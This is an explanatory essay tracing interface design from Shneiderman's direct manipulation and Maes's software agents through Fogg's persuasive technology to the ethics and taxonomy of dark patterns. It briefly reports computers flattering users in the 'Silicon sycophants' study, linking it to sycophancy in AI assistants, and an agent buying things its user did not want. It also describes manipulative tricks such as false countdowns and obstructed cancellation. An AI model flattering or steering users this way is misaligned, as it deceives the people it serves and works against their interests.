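# Persuasive technology, dark patterns and the ideal of an interface that does not steer its user

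## What interface designers meant by leaving the user in control

An interface is the part of a machine that a person sees and handles, such as the buttons and display on a microwave oven. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies computer interfaces, have argued for decades about how much a computer should do without being asked. Some designers want it to wait for commands, while others want it to predict what the user wants and start doing it. Both groups assumed that the computer would serve the user's own goals.

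Other builders have wanted interactive systems to change what people do. Steering means acting on a person so that they do, choose or believe what the system or its owner aims at. For example, some video services start the next episode automatically because the owner earns more when people keep watching. Influence without such an aim is not steering. A weather forecast may keep someone at home, but the forecaster was not trying to do that.

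The non-steering ideal is a designer's commitment to build systems that serve users' existing goals without trying to change them. A pocket calculator meets this ideal about as well as anything does, since it adds whatever figures the user types and its maker gains nothing from one total over another. The designers who came closest to stating the ideal did not use this name for it, but wrote about control, mastery and responsibility. The most persistent of them was Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland.

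### Direct manipulation and the user's responsibility

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation for a style he had noticed in systems that were already successful. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* reduces it to three principles. The objects and actions that matter stay visible. The user works by physical actions, such as pointing and dragging, or by pressing labelled buttons, without having to learn a complicated command language. Every action is quick, small and reversible, and its result shows at once. Dragging a file into a folder, and dragging it back out if that was a mistake, follows all three principles.

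His own demonstrations were more ambitious. One was FilmFinder, which he showed on video during the debate published in Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). It plots 1,500 films as coloured points, with year of release along the bottom and popularity up the side. Users narrow the set with sliders, the picture updates within a tenth of a second, and titles appear once fewer than 25 films remain. A version of the same software plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan, which the rules capped at 25. Shneiderman's team saw odd lines in the plot and suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the points they found that the lines were drug busts, in which young people from one county had come in on the same day on the same charge of narcotics possession. He argued that it was hard to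 see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern of that kind.

Shneiderman valued user control partly because it makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Users who can see what each action does can predict the result of the next one, so they have little excuse for disowning it. He called the "clear placement of responsibility for failures" a critical issue for designers, and complained that advocates of software agents usually avoided it. He had made the point with newspaper clippings in a January 1993 column for *IEEE Software*. One headline read "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which seemed to him to absolve the human operators. He expected users to feel less responsible for failures if designers convinced them that computers were intelligent. He preferred metaphors such as driving, piloting and steering, in which the person directs the machine.

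The evidence for this position is uneven. Shneiderman reported that usability studies at Maryland showed that users want the feeling of mastery, and that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar tool for house-hunting than with queries in ordinary language. He supported the claim that control makes people take responsibility more with reasoning and clippings than with measurements. Responsibility can also be divided, as he found with his own camera. At one of the debates, Maes suggested that its autofocus was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it at the time, and nearly all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought Wexelblat and the manufacturer might each share some of it.

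Shneiderman still holds this position. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), he proposes adding check boxes for goal, style, tone and format to a chatbot's blank prompt window. He argues that such a panel removes the suggestion of a human-like agent and makes users' responsibility for the results clearer. The paper also includes an objection from Chirag Shah, who studies how people seek information, to the idea that a computer is just a tool. Shah wrote that a hammer "does not reshape what users believe they know". In the 1990s the main objection was more practical and concerned workload.

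### Agents that learn and take the initiative

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought people would soon have too much to do on their computers to do it all by hand. Direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and watch every event. That had suited professionals twenty years earlier, whose files stayed where they put them. But by 1997 the Web was constantly changing, many new users had no training, and there was more and more to keep track of. Maes argued that overloaded people eventually have to delegate, and that software should let them.

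The software agents she proposed work from a user's habits and preferences, act without a command, keep running while the user does something else, and adapt as the user's interests change. Henry Lieberman's Letizia collected keywords from the pages a person read and followed links ahead of the reader to find more on the same subjects. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could set it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until nearly two months had passed.

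*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had described how such a program could learn its user's habits, with one prototype for e-mail and another for scheduling meetings. Each time the user acts, the agent stores the action and the situation (who sent the message, the words in its subject line, whether the user has replied). When a new message arrives, the agent measures how much it differs from each stored case, giving most weight to the features that have best predicted the user's actions so far. It then takes the closest few cases, say five, and picks the action with the strongest support among them.

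The agent also computes a confidence level, which depends on how close the matches are and how well they agree. Above a "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts and keeps a record the user can inspect. The user sets both thresholds separately for each action, and can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Programmers choose which features to record, but the examples, corrections and thresholds come from the user. The method doesn't represent what the agent's owner might want the user to do.

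Maes and Kozierok agreed with Shneiderman that an agent that was highly capable and autonomous from the start would leave its user feeling a loss of control and understanding. Their solution was an agent that started with very little knowledge, so that the user had time to learn how it made decisions, and that explained each suggestion by pointing to similar past cases. By 1997 Maes held that users of any agent must understand it well enough to trust it and know its limits, and must be able to hand tasks over without ever feeling out of control.

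### What the 1997 debate was about

Shneiderman and Maes debated in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and again in March at CHI 97 in Atlanta, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. The CHI 97 press release *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997) predicted a "huge impact" on interface design and a conference attendance of about 2,500.

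Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, set out the two positions. Maes wrote that people and agents would both start tasks and monitor events "to meet a user's goals". Shneiderman doubted that a program could work out a user's intentions so easily, and thought people would do better to pick what they wanted from a visual display. They disagreed about who should act and whether software could tell what the user wanted, but neither disputed that the user's wants were the ones that counted.

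Maes and Shneiderman moved closer still in the published exchange. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Giving up some control troubled her no more than leaving a car with a mechanic. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive algorithms "below the table" as long as the interface above it stayed predictable, much as an engine adjusts itself while the driver only turns the key. Maes agreed that people should answer for the agents they run. Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* quotes a 1995 interview in which she had already anticipated the difficulty. One of her examples was an agent "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf". In that example, the agent acts against its user's wishes, but she did not suggest that anybody might profit from the purchase.

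Shneiderman raised deception as an objection to anthropomorphic interfaces, which present the computer as a person with a face or a chatty manner. He said this "misleads the designers, it deceives the users", and added that it makes people anxious, makes computers less predictable and weakens responsibility. He treated deception as one of several defects, a by-product of a poor metaphor that a better designer would drop. His examples were failed products such as chatty bank tellers and Microsoft's Bob, which used cartoon characters as on-screen partners. He did not discuss companies that deceive users for profit. The charge has lasted. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) divide such deception into levels.

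Neither speaker considered a system built to change what its user wants, perhaps partly because of the kind of user they had in mind. Advocates of adaptive software often cited video games that speed up as the player advances. Shneiderman answered that games are unlike most work, where users have "external goals and motivations". Unlike an office worker, somebody looking for a film on a free evening may not have a task in mind, and Maes acknowledged that users sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion. Such a user has few goals for the system to serve, so the suggestion largely determines what they choose. Maes had helped to found the company behind Firefly, which recommended entertainment, yet nobody in the published exchange asked whose interests its recommendations would serve.

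Jaron Lanier had already warned in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* that once people saw the world through agents, "advertising will transform into the art of controlling agents", whether by bribery or by hacking. Both debaters knew his criticisms. Maes answered his charge that agents make people dumb, and Shneiderman's paper on direct manipulation cites the essay, but neither of them addressed the warning about advertising. Lanier himself had listed it among the practical problems he wanted out of the way before his real complaint, which was that people shrink themselves to make the software look smart. Much later, in *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) did name the use of covertly collected private data for targeted advertising as a danger.

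### The benevolent assistant

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, published two years after the debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research saw no reason to choose between automation and direct manipulation and looked for ways to combine them. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software may take the next step.

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook e-mail and calendar program. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates from the text how likely the user is to want to schedule something. His team first trained it to make this estimate on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut weighs the estimate against the benefits and drawbacks of acting, then does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it cannot work out the day, it shows the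 most relevant week and leaves the rest to the user. If it asks a question and gets no reply, it waits a while, makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. Users can also switch to a manual mode and click an icon when they need help.

Horvitz wrote that he wanted LookOut to have the sensibility of an "intuitive, courteous butler". Shneiderman had said in 1993 that designers should aim higher than a computer that behaves like an intelligent butler. Horvitz still conceded much of Shneiderman's argument. Most of the twelve principles in Horvitz's paper deal with an agent's uncertainty about the user and with limiting the trouble its mistakes cause, for instance by making the agent easy to dismiss.

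The tenth principle is that an agent should have default behaviours and courtesies "that match social expectations for a benevolent assistant". Horvitz discusses the courtesies in some detail, such as when to interrupt and how to withdraw, but says much less about the benevolence. He treats the user's goal as the unknown that the software must estimate, and assumes that the software will then pursue that goal. This was a reasonable assumption for a calendar tool in 1999, and Maes and Shneiderman had made it too.

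Some people at CHI 97 did not share that assumption. Besides the Atlanta debate, the conference hosted the first meeting on computers as persuaders, a special interest group that B.J. Fogg of Stanford University proposed under the name captology. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) gave examples of what the group's members might design, including a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more fruit and vegetables and a web agent that persuades a retired couple to keep working on their home page even though it seems difficult.

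## Persuasive technology: computers built to change what people do

The people who met in Atlanta to discuss captology agreed that it was worth studying, but they kept getting stuck because they had no shared definitions. A year later, *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something. It defined captology as the study of computers that people use for this purpose. Fogg built the name from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies".

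Because the definition includes reinforcement, it covers games designed to keep players going for another hour as well as those designed to get them started. It also covers attempts that fail, such as a heart-rate alarm that every jogger ignores. It excludes unintended effects, so a spreadsheet program that changes how a company makes decisions is a persuasive technology only if somebody meant it to have that effect.

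### Whose intent counts

Fogg used the weather to explain why persuasion needs intent. A rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because a storm has no intentions. If an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, he added, the storm might count as a persuasive tactic.

Fogg held that computers have no intentions, and that the persuasive nature of a computer "does not reside with the object itself". Under his idea of inherited intent, a computer has persuasive intent only through the people who make, distribute or adopt it. He called the intent endogenous when it comes from the maker, as with the Health Hero video games, whose designers wanted children to develop good health habits. It is exogenous when it comes from whoever passes the technology on, as in his example of a mother who gives her son a Palm Pilot, a pocket-sized electronic organiser, in the hope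 that he will become more organised. It is autogenous when it comes from the user, such as a person who buys a calorie-counting device to change their own eating.

So two identical devices can differ in whether they are persuasive. If the son had bought the Palm Pilot himself, just to store telephone numbers, nobody would have been trying to change him. Fogg admitted that his categories overlap and that working out other people's intentions is "tricky business", since an observer can wrongly see intent or fail to notice it.

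The source of the intent also matters for the non-steering ideal. The owner of the calorie counter chose it because they want to eat differently. It may change much of what they do, but the goal is their own, so a designer could build it and still hold to the ideal. The mother's gift serves her goal, which her son may not share. Health Hero is less clear, because a child who sits down to play a video game is probably not looking for help with health habits.

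Fogg thought captology should concentrate on endogenous intent, because in those cases the designers have built the persuasive strategies into the technology, while in other cases persuasion depends heavily on outside circumstances. This focus fits a little awkwardly with his claim that intent comes only from people, since the techniques are in the machine and stay there when it changes owners. For example, a casino that buys a slot machine also gets the animation its designers added to keep gamblers playing.

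### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg grouped the techniques by the role a computer plays for its user. As a tool, it makes something possible or easier, which can be enough to change what people do. His example was a Polar heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range. A runner who hears it can slow down or speed up at once. Fogg thought the device might also make people more confident that they could exercise effectively, and so more likely to keep to a programme.

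A computer used as a medium persuades by providing an experience. Visitors to HIV Roulette, an exhibit at the Exploratorium in San Francisco, made imaginary choices about sexual behaviour and saw how each would affect their chances of contracting HIV. The persuasion worked by showing visitors cause and effect in a setting where a bad choice did no harm.

A computer becomes a social actor when people respond to it somewhat as they would to another person. Fogg thought this happened when a machine had a voice or a face, played a role such as coach or pet, or followed social rules such as greeting people and taking turns. In the CD-ROM about fruit and vegetables that he had mentioned in 1997, for example, a character called HB guided children through the program, encouraged them to eat more of both, and praised them when they did.

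One device can play all three roles, as in Fogg's design for an office bin that encourages people to recycle paper. The bin would weigh the paper and calculate how many trees the recycling had saved, show a picture of a tree that grew as the bin filled, and thank people aloud. In what he called a more extreme version, a humanlike tree would smile or tell funny stories. The bin's endogenous intent would come from its designers, and its exogenous intent from the managers who installed it.

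In *Persuasive Technology*, the book that followed in 2002, Fogg divided persuasive tools into seven types. They include reduction, which makes something simpler; suggestion, which depends on stepping in at the right time; and conditioning, which rewards the behaviour the designer wants. He also listed the advantages that computers have over human persuaders. Computers are persistent, can store and use huge amounts of data, and can reach many people through the same software. In his chapter on ethics, however, he treated persistence as a concern.

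### Motivation, ability and a prompt

Fogg later proposed a more general account of when people act. *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009) argues that a person does something only if, at the same moment, they are sufficiently motivated, are able to do it, and receive a trigger. Fogg later renamed the trigger a prompt.

Suppose a man buys the calorie counter because he wants to lose weight. It reminds him to record his lunch at two o'clock, when he is usually driving back to work. He has the motivation and gets the prompt, but he can't type while driving. By evening he could record it, but nothing reminds him, so on most days he records nothing. Warning him about heart disease wouldn't help, since he already wants to lose weight. A designer who used the model would send the reminder when he sits down to eat and let him choose from a list of his usual lunches instead of entering every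 ingredient.

The word "sufficiently" makes the model hard to test, because if someone fails to act, a designer can always say afterwards that one of the three factors fell short. The model is more useful as a checklist, and Fogg claimed, among other benefits, that it gives design teams a shared way of thinking about behaviour.

The checklist also works for behaviour that users don't want to perform. A software company might want its customers' home addresses, which few of them are keen to give. It can ask during installation, when they want to get the program running, and make the form quicker to fill in than to avoid. The request is the prompt, the quick form makes the behaviour easy, and the customers' desire to finish the installation provides the motivation. The model leaves out whose goal the behaviour serves.

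### Flattery and favours from a computer

Fogg's idea that computers can be social actors came out of laboratory work at Stanford, much of it with Clifford Nass. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer as they do to flattery from a person. Each of 41 participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. Those in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance.

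Flattered participants still felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly than people who received neutral feedback. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise. The title anticipates what researchers now call sycophancy in AI assistants, though the experimenters planned the flattery in this study.

These results were all reports of feelings and opinions. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) wanted to show that a computer could change what people do. They used reciprocity, the social rule that people should help those who have helped them, and randomly assigned 76 participants to four groups.

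Each participant first used a computer that appeared to search the Web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a seemingly unrelated second task, they could help a computer build a colour palette to match human perception by making as many colour comparisons on the screen as they liked. Half of each group stayed at the same computer, and the others moved to an identical one.

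Among people who had received good help, those who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons, and those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds against 60, and reported feeling happier. Fogg and Nass found that their work was better too, but this result is harder to interpret because the measure was the number of correct answers, 4.47 against 3.19, and people who make nearly twice as many comparisons have more chances to get some right.

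The experiment also produced what Fogg and Nass called retaliation. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed at the same computer did worse work and were in a worse mood than those who moved to another. Fogg and Nass don't say whether those who stayed also did fewer comparisons or spent less time.

Fogg and Nass suggested that a program might not need to do any extra work to benefit from reciprocity, since its designers could present what it already did in a way that made users feel they owed something in return. If a program had performed badly, its designers could bring in a different agent for the next task, so that users' annoyance would not carry over to it. Both suggestions change how the user feels about the program without making it more helpful. Fogg and Nass left the question of when such persuasion would be beneficial and ethical to further research and debate.

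Small experiments like these are good at isolating a cause. The computers were identical and seats were assigned at random, so something about staying with the same machine probably explains the difference in effort. But the reciprocity study had only about 19 people in each group and the flattery study about 14, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The behaviour was also trivial. Participants spent 44 extra seconds comparing colours, whereas Fogg and Nass hoped to help people follow a doctor's regimen or manage their money. Neither study can show that a computer's praise or favours would still work after a month.

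There is also some doubt about whether people still react this way. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a related experiment that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994. A computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People tend to be more polite about an interviewer when he asks about himself than when somebody else asks about him, and in 1994 participants seemed to treat the computer the same way. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

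Heyselaar's explanation is that desktop computers were a novel kind of social partner in the early 1990s and no longer are. The original effect may also have been smaller than it appeared, or due to chance, and a single replication can't determine which explanation is right. Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now assume all computers share information. The replication did not test flattery or reciprocity, which would need separate replications. Results for newer machines also vary. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*, which covers 54 papers, found mixed results for robots' social character and persuasive strategies, and more consistent results for factors such as the context of the interaction.

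### Whether persuasive systems work

By 2014 there were enough studies of complete systems to review them together. For *Do Persuasive Technologies Persuade?*, Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen (2014) searched a large database of academic papers for "persuasive technology" and "captology" and found 95 usable studies. Positive results were reported in 52, partly positive results in 36, and negative results or none in 7. Hamari and colleagues concluded that persuasive technologies do seem to persuade people.

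The review lists several problems with the research that make this conclusion less secure. Among studies that reported a sample size, the median was 26 people. Some experiments had no control group and relied on what users thought of the system. Most studies were very short, so participants may have been responding to the novelty. Many tested a whole system at once, so it is impossible to tell which part had an effect. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results.

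*Trends in Persuasive Technologies for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior*, a newer review published in 2020, shows the same pattern. It covers 170 studies of systems meant to get people to move more, and counts 87 as fully successful, 50 as partly successful and 4 as unsuccessful. The other 29 either did not evaluate the system or did not specify an outcome. The review concludes that persuasive technologies are effective.

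If we leave out those 29, the share of studies reporting at least some success is 97%, which is suspiciously high. Heyselaar calculated that an experiment comparing two groups needs about 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Studies with a few dozen participants should often miss such an effect even when it is real. The near absence of failures suggests that researchers left some of them unpublished, or that they measured several outcomes and could usually find one that had improved. Counting successes also doesn't show how large or lasting the changes were. The results suggest that some of these systems help some people, at least for a while.

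Hamari and his co-authors found that 47% of the studies concerned health and exercise and another 21% concerned ecological behaviour, such as saving energy. Only six concerned commerce or marketing. They noticed that designers mostly used persuasive technology for things people were already willing to do but found difficult to start or keep up. They thought it important to distinguish this from persuading people to do something valuable only to the designer. The evidence that persuasive technology works therefore comes largely from cases in which the system's owner and user wanted much the same thing, and we can learn little from it about systems whose owners want something else.

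### The captologists' ethics

Fogg knew that people could use the same methods for worse ends. His 1998 paper included four systems that he thought might be ethically questionable, with a rough account of who stood to gain and lose from each.

| System | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A slot machine with animation and narration that make gambling more compelling | The manufacturer and casinos | Gamblers, who lose money and time |
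| A system that records what employees do on the Web | The company | Employees, who lose privacy and trust |
| A system that monitors whether restaurant staff wash their hands after using the toilet | Diners | Staff, who lose privacy and trust |
| An installer that seems to require registration, then dials the company automatically to transfer personal information | The company | Users, who lose personal information |

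Fogg called this analysis highly subjective, but he thought it showed what was wrong with these cases. In most of them, a company gains profit or information while individuals lose money, privacy or freedom. The other systems in his paper would probably benefit everybody. He did not think one set of rules could cover every case, because people's values differ widely. Still, he asked all designers of persuasive systems to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom.

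The installer is easy to judge by these values because it misleads people about whether they have a choice, which designers would now call a dark pattern. The slot machine is harder to judge because it need not lie to gamblers or collect anything about them, and they are free to walk away, yet it may do them more harm than the installer. Counting gains and losses identifies the problem, but it also puts the slot machine in the same list as the hand-washing monitor, which many diners would be glad to have. Fogg's 2002 book developed the method into seven steps, the last of which is for analysts to acknowledge their own values and assumptions.

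In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) proposed eight principles and suggested treating them as risk factors, so that a design becomes more doubtful with each one it violates. One principle forbids misinforming people in order to persuade them. Another requires designers to disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The last, which they called the golden rule of persuasion, is that designers should never try to persuade people of something the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

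They also collected troubling designs, which they asked students to invent every year. My Secret Pal was a doll that would tell children its secrets, relying again on the rule of reciprocity to get them to tell it theirs. The children wouldn't know that their parents could later search the record. The Missionary was a glowing necklace for religious converts, who would have to recharge it regularly at a place of worship. If they stopped coming, its signal would fade and a central computer would alert missionaries, who would go out to restore their faith.

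My Secret Pal seems to fail the golden rule, since few adults would agree to confide in a toy that reported to somebody else. The Missionary might pass, because a devout designer could sincerely welcome a device that kept them from losing their faith. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander saw that some people would consent to being persuaded of things that many others find objectionable, and relied on their other principles to limit the damage. But the rule depends only on what the designer would accept, whereas the non-steering ideal starts from what the user wants. A designer who loves running at dawn could follow the rule and still pester people who would rather sleep.

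Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander agreed with Fogg that a machine has no intentions and can't be at fault. If a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, they argued, its creators and purchasers are responsible, along with the gamblers. Shneiderman had wanted responsibility to rest clearly with users who were in control, but Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander spread it more widely because somebody had built the machine to influence the user's choice. They also held designers at fault for unintended harm that the designers could reasonably have predicted. In their example, a stranger takes a persuader's advice to eat more fruit and dies of an allergy to kumquats. The persuader is not to blame if the allergy is very rare, but would be if it were common.

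### Effects that nobody intended

Fogg's definition of persuasion excludes changes in people that nobody intended, even large and predictable ones, which left captology without a word for them. Bernardine Atkinson proposed "compusuasion" for the unintended effects of persuasive designs on behaviour and attitudes in *Captology: A Critical Review* (2006), a review of Fogg's 2002 book that followed up another reviewer's concerns about what the book's ethics left out.

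The criticism is only partly fair. Fogg had asked researchers in 1998 to study unintended side effects, and his book has a section on who is responsible for them. Still, a definition can influence what researchers study. The proceedings of the *First International Conference on Persuasive Technology for Human Well-Being* (2006), where Atkinson's review appeared, describe persuasive technology as having the "explicit purpose" of changing attitudes and behaviour. A researcher using that description will naturally ask whether a system achieved its purpose. If an exercise program got people walking but also made them anxious about every day they missed, researchers who only counted steps would consider it a success.

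Atkinson also argued that designers should reveal their intent as soon as someone starts using a program. This rule is stricter than Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's principle, which allows exceptions for a good cause. It would have defeated the installer, which depended on people not realising that they could refuse. It would do less about the slot machine, since most gamblers already know that the casino wants their money. It can't help with compusuasion, because designers can't announce an effect they did not intend. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* (2024) adds that the uncertainty of data-driven systems and the number of people who make them have made traditional ethical assessment difficult.

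Fogg's remedy was education. He thought people who understood persuasive technology could use it to improve their own lives and would recognise when somebody was using it on them. He also wanted researchers to act as watchdogs who would publish their findings and, if necessary, take action against harmful products. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab, which he founded, later defended its record by pointing out that it had taught the ethics of persuasion since soon after it opened in 1997 and required all its students and members to read the 1998 paper. Such teaching could help designers who wanted to treat users well, but it gave a company that profited from a misleading installer no reason to stop using it.

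## Dark patterns: designs that work against the user

Designs like Fogg's misleading installer had no common name in 1998. In 2010, Harry Brignull, a British designer of websites and apps, set up a website to collect examples and called them dark patterns. In design, a pattern is a standard solution that people reuse, such as the basket icon in the corner of an online shop. Brignull's examples were tricks that companies had started to reuse in the same way.

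### From a list of tricks to a definition

Brignull described dark patterns as tricks that make people buy or sign up for "things that you didn't mean to" (quoted in Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019, *Dark Patterns at Scale*). He wanted to make users aware of the tricks and gave each one a memorable name. A roach motel, named after a brand of cockroach trap, makes a subscription easy to start and hard to end. He has since renamed his website about dark patterns Deceptive Patterns.

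*Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) says that Brignull's list lacks scientific rigour but captures the essence of the subject. It also describes a separate 2010 effort by Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk, who spent a year working with 22 undergraduates to collect malicious interfaces and added ideas from about 75 people at a hackers' conference.

In 2018 Colin Gray and his colleagues asked how designers come to make dark patterns. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) recounts that they named five types. Nagging repeats a request, obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, and sneaking hides or delays information. Interface interference makes some options more prominent than others, and forced action requires the user to do something extra before continuing.

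Gray later worked with another group on an ontology, an organised vocabulary for a field. According to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025), they assessed over 200 dark patterns and identified 64 types on three levels. The top level holds strategies that could appear in any technology, and the bottom level holds designs that depend on their setting. For example, obstruction is a top-level strategy, the roach motel is one form of it, and an account that its owner can't delete is one form of roach motel.

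A shared vocabulary helps regulators and researchers mean the same thing, but it doesn't explain why a design counts as a dark pattern. Mathur and his colleagues define one as a design that benefits an online service by getting users to make decisions they might not make if they knew all the facts and could choose freely.

In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer reviewed 20 papers along with laws and regulators' documents, and found no single feature that all the definitions shared. They suggested that researchers should say which kind of wrong they have in mind. A hidden fee, for example, may leave the buyer worse off. It may also harm other people, because shoppers who can't compare prices give honest sellers less reason to keep theirs low. It may break a regulator's rule, or interfere with the buyer's autonomy, meaning their ability to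 make their own decisions for their own reasons.

A design can make a decision for a user without harming her. Suppose a shop signs a customer up to its newsletter through a box she never noticed, and she turns out to enjoy it. Under a definition based on harm to the buyer, the box would not be a dark pattern, because she has lost nothing, but it would be one under a definition based on autonomy, because the shop made the decision for her. The non-steering ideal also rules out the box, because getting the newsletter was the shop's goal and not one she came with.

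### How the tricks work

Hidden costs are charges that appear only at the end of a purchase. Mathur and his colleagues found that a florist's website added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" on the last step of an order. A customer who had seen the full price at the start could have compared it with another florist's. By the last step, she has chosen a bouquet and typed in two addresses, and she doesn't want to waste that effort. This is the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it, even though that can't be recovered.

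Preselected boxes rely on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already in place. A shop selling phone accessories used ticked boxes to add extras such as a USB charger to the customer's basket. Careful shoppers can untick the boxes, so the shop makes money on the extras from customers who don't, including those who never saw the boxes.

Some companies obstruct cancellation by making it much harder to leave than to join. One American sporting goods shop made it easy to join its buyers' club online, but its terms of service required members to telephone to leave. Mathur and his colleagues don't connect this pattern with any cognitive bias, and it may not depend on one. The member knows he wants to leave and how to do it, but he is short of time and patience, and he risks another payment for as long as he puts off the call. In Fogg's behaviour model, the company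 has reduced his ability to leave without changing his motivation.

False urgency exploits the scarcity bias, which leads people to value something more when they think it is about to run out. The clothing site JustFab put a 60-minute countdown on a special offer that was still valid after the countdown finished. Shoppers who believe such a deadline is real give themselves less time to look for a better price or decide that they don't need the item.

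Shaming wording usually appears on the button for declining an offer. Many shops offer a discount in return for an email address, and some label the decline button with a phrase such as "No thanks, I hate saving money". The label uses the framing effect, in which people decide differently when the same choice is worded differently. Hardly anyone can believe that the label describes them, but feeling slightly foolish may be enough to make some people enter their address.

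Nagging wears people down by repeating a request. An app may ask for permission to send notifications and offer only "OK" and "Not now". If the user picks "Not now", the app asks again later, but it has no need to ask again once the user picks "OK". Somebody who refuses nineteen times and then gives in once, while hurrying to find a train ticket, ends up with the notifications.

### Persuasion, coercion and bad design

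Fogg used the word persuasion for any attempt to change what people do or think. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum use it more narrowly in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define persuasion as openly giving people reasons and leaving them to decide, and coercion as taking away every acceptable alternative, as a robber does with a gun. The robber's victim understands the situation and hands over the money for a good reason.

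In their account, manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Deception is one way of doing this, because people who hold a false belief will reason from it. A gym selling annual memberships could persuade people by explaining that membership costs less than paying for two visits a week. It could coerce them by arranging for a local employer to dismiss staff who don't join. Or it could manipulate them by preselecting annual membership on the form for booking a single visit and hoping that nobody looks closely.

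Their account requires manipulation to be hidden, which fits some dark patterns better than others. A preselected box or a false countdown stops working once the user sees what it is doing. Shaming wording, however, is not covert, as Mathur and his colleagues say. It would still count under a slightly wider definition, in which manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, and is often but not necessarily hidden.

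Even the wider definition does not fit obstructed cancellation well. The member who has to telephone to cancel is reasoning well and can see the obstacle. His situation is closer to mild coercion, since the company has made the option he wants take more time and effort without quite removing it. So dark patterns and manipulation overlap, but neither category contains the other. Manipulation also happens without any interface, for instance when a salesman invents a rival buyer.

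The weaknesses that dark patterns exploit can also be used for good purposes. A nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any of them, may use the default effect to help people save for retirement.

Bad design can look very much like a dark pattern, because people often can't find a button simply because nobody thought carefully about where to put it. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a test with two conditions. To count as a dark pattern, the software must lack something that people would normally expect from a function of that kind, and the difference must benefit the owner at the user's expense. If nobody can find a shop's "buy" button, that is just bad design, since the shop loses sales, but a "cancel" button that nobody can find meets the second condition because the shop keeps collecting money from customers who want to leave.

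The test doesn't require anyone to have planned the trick, and researchers disagree about whether a definition should. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write of designers who "knowingly confuse users". That would exclude a cancel button left out by accident, no matter how much money the company made from the omission. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), which is about automatic detection of dark patterns, warns that a site's administrator may not have intended a detected pattern. Some patterns also emerge when a company tests several versions of a page and keeps the one that sells the most.

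A definition that leaves out intent is easier to apply, because an outsider can see what a page does but rarely why it was designed that way. But it relies more on judging whether the design works against the user, which is not always easy.

### A truthful timer and a last offer

Suppose a shop's web page counts down to midnight, when its sale really does end. Nothing on the page is false, and a shopper who has already decided to buy a coat would be glad to know the deadline.

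Mathur and his colleagues nevertheless counted every countdown timer they found as a dark pattern, including those they could not show to be deceptive, reasoning that a timer can make people feel rushed without their realising it. Rijo (2026) gives some support to this view in *Explaining dark pattern*, which locates the manipulation in the structure of the screen and notes that every price on it may be accurate. Mathur and his colleagues also admit a grey area, such as a timer that tells customers how long they have to order to get free shipping.

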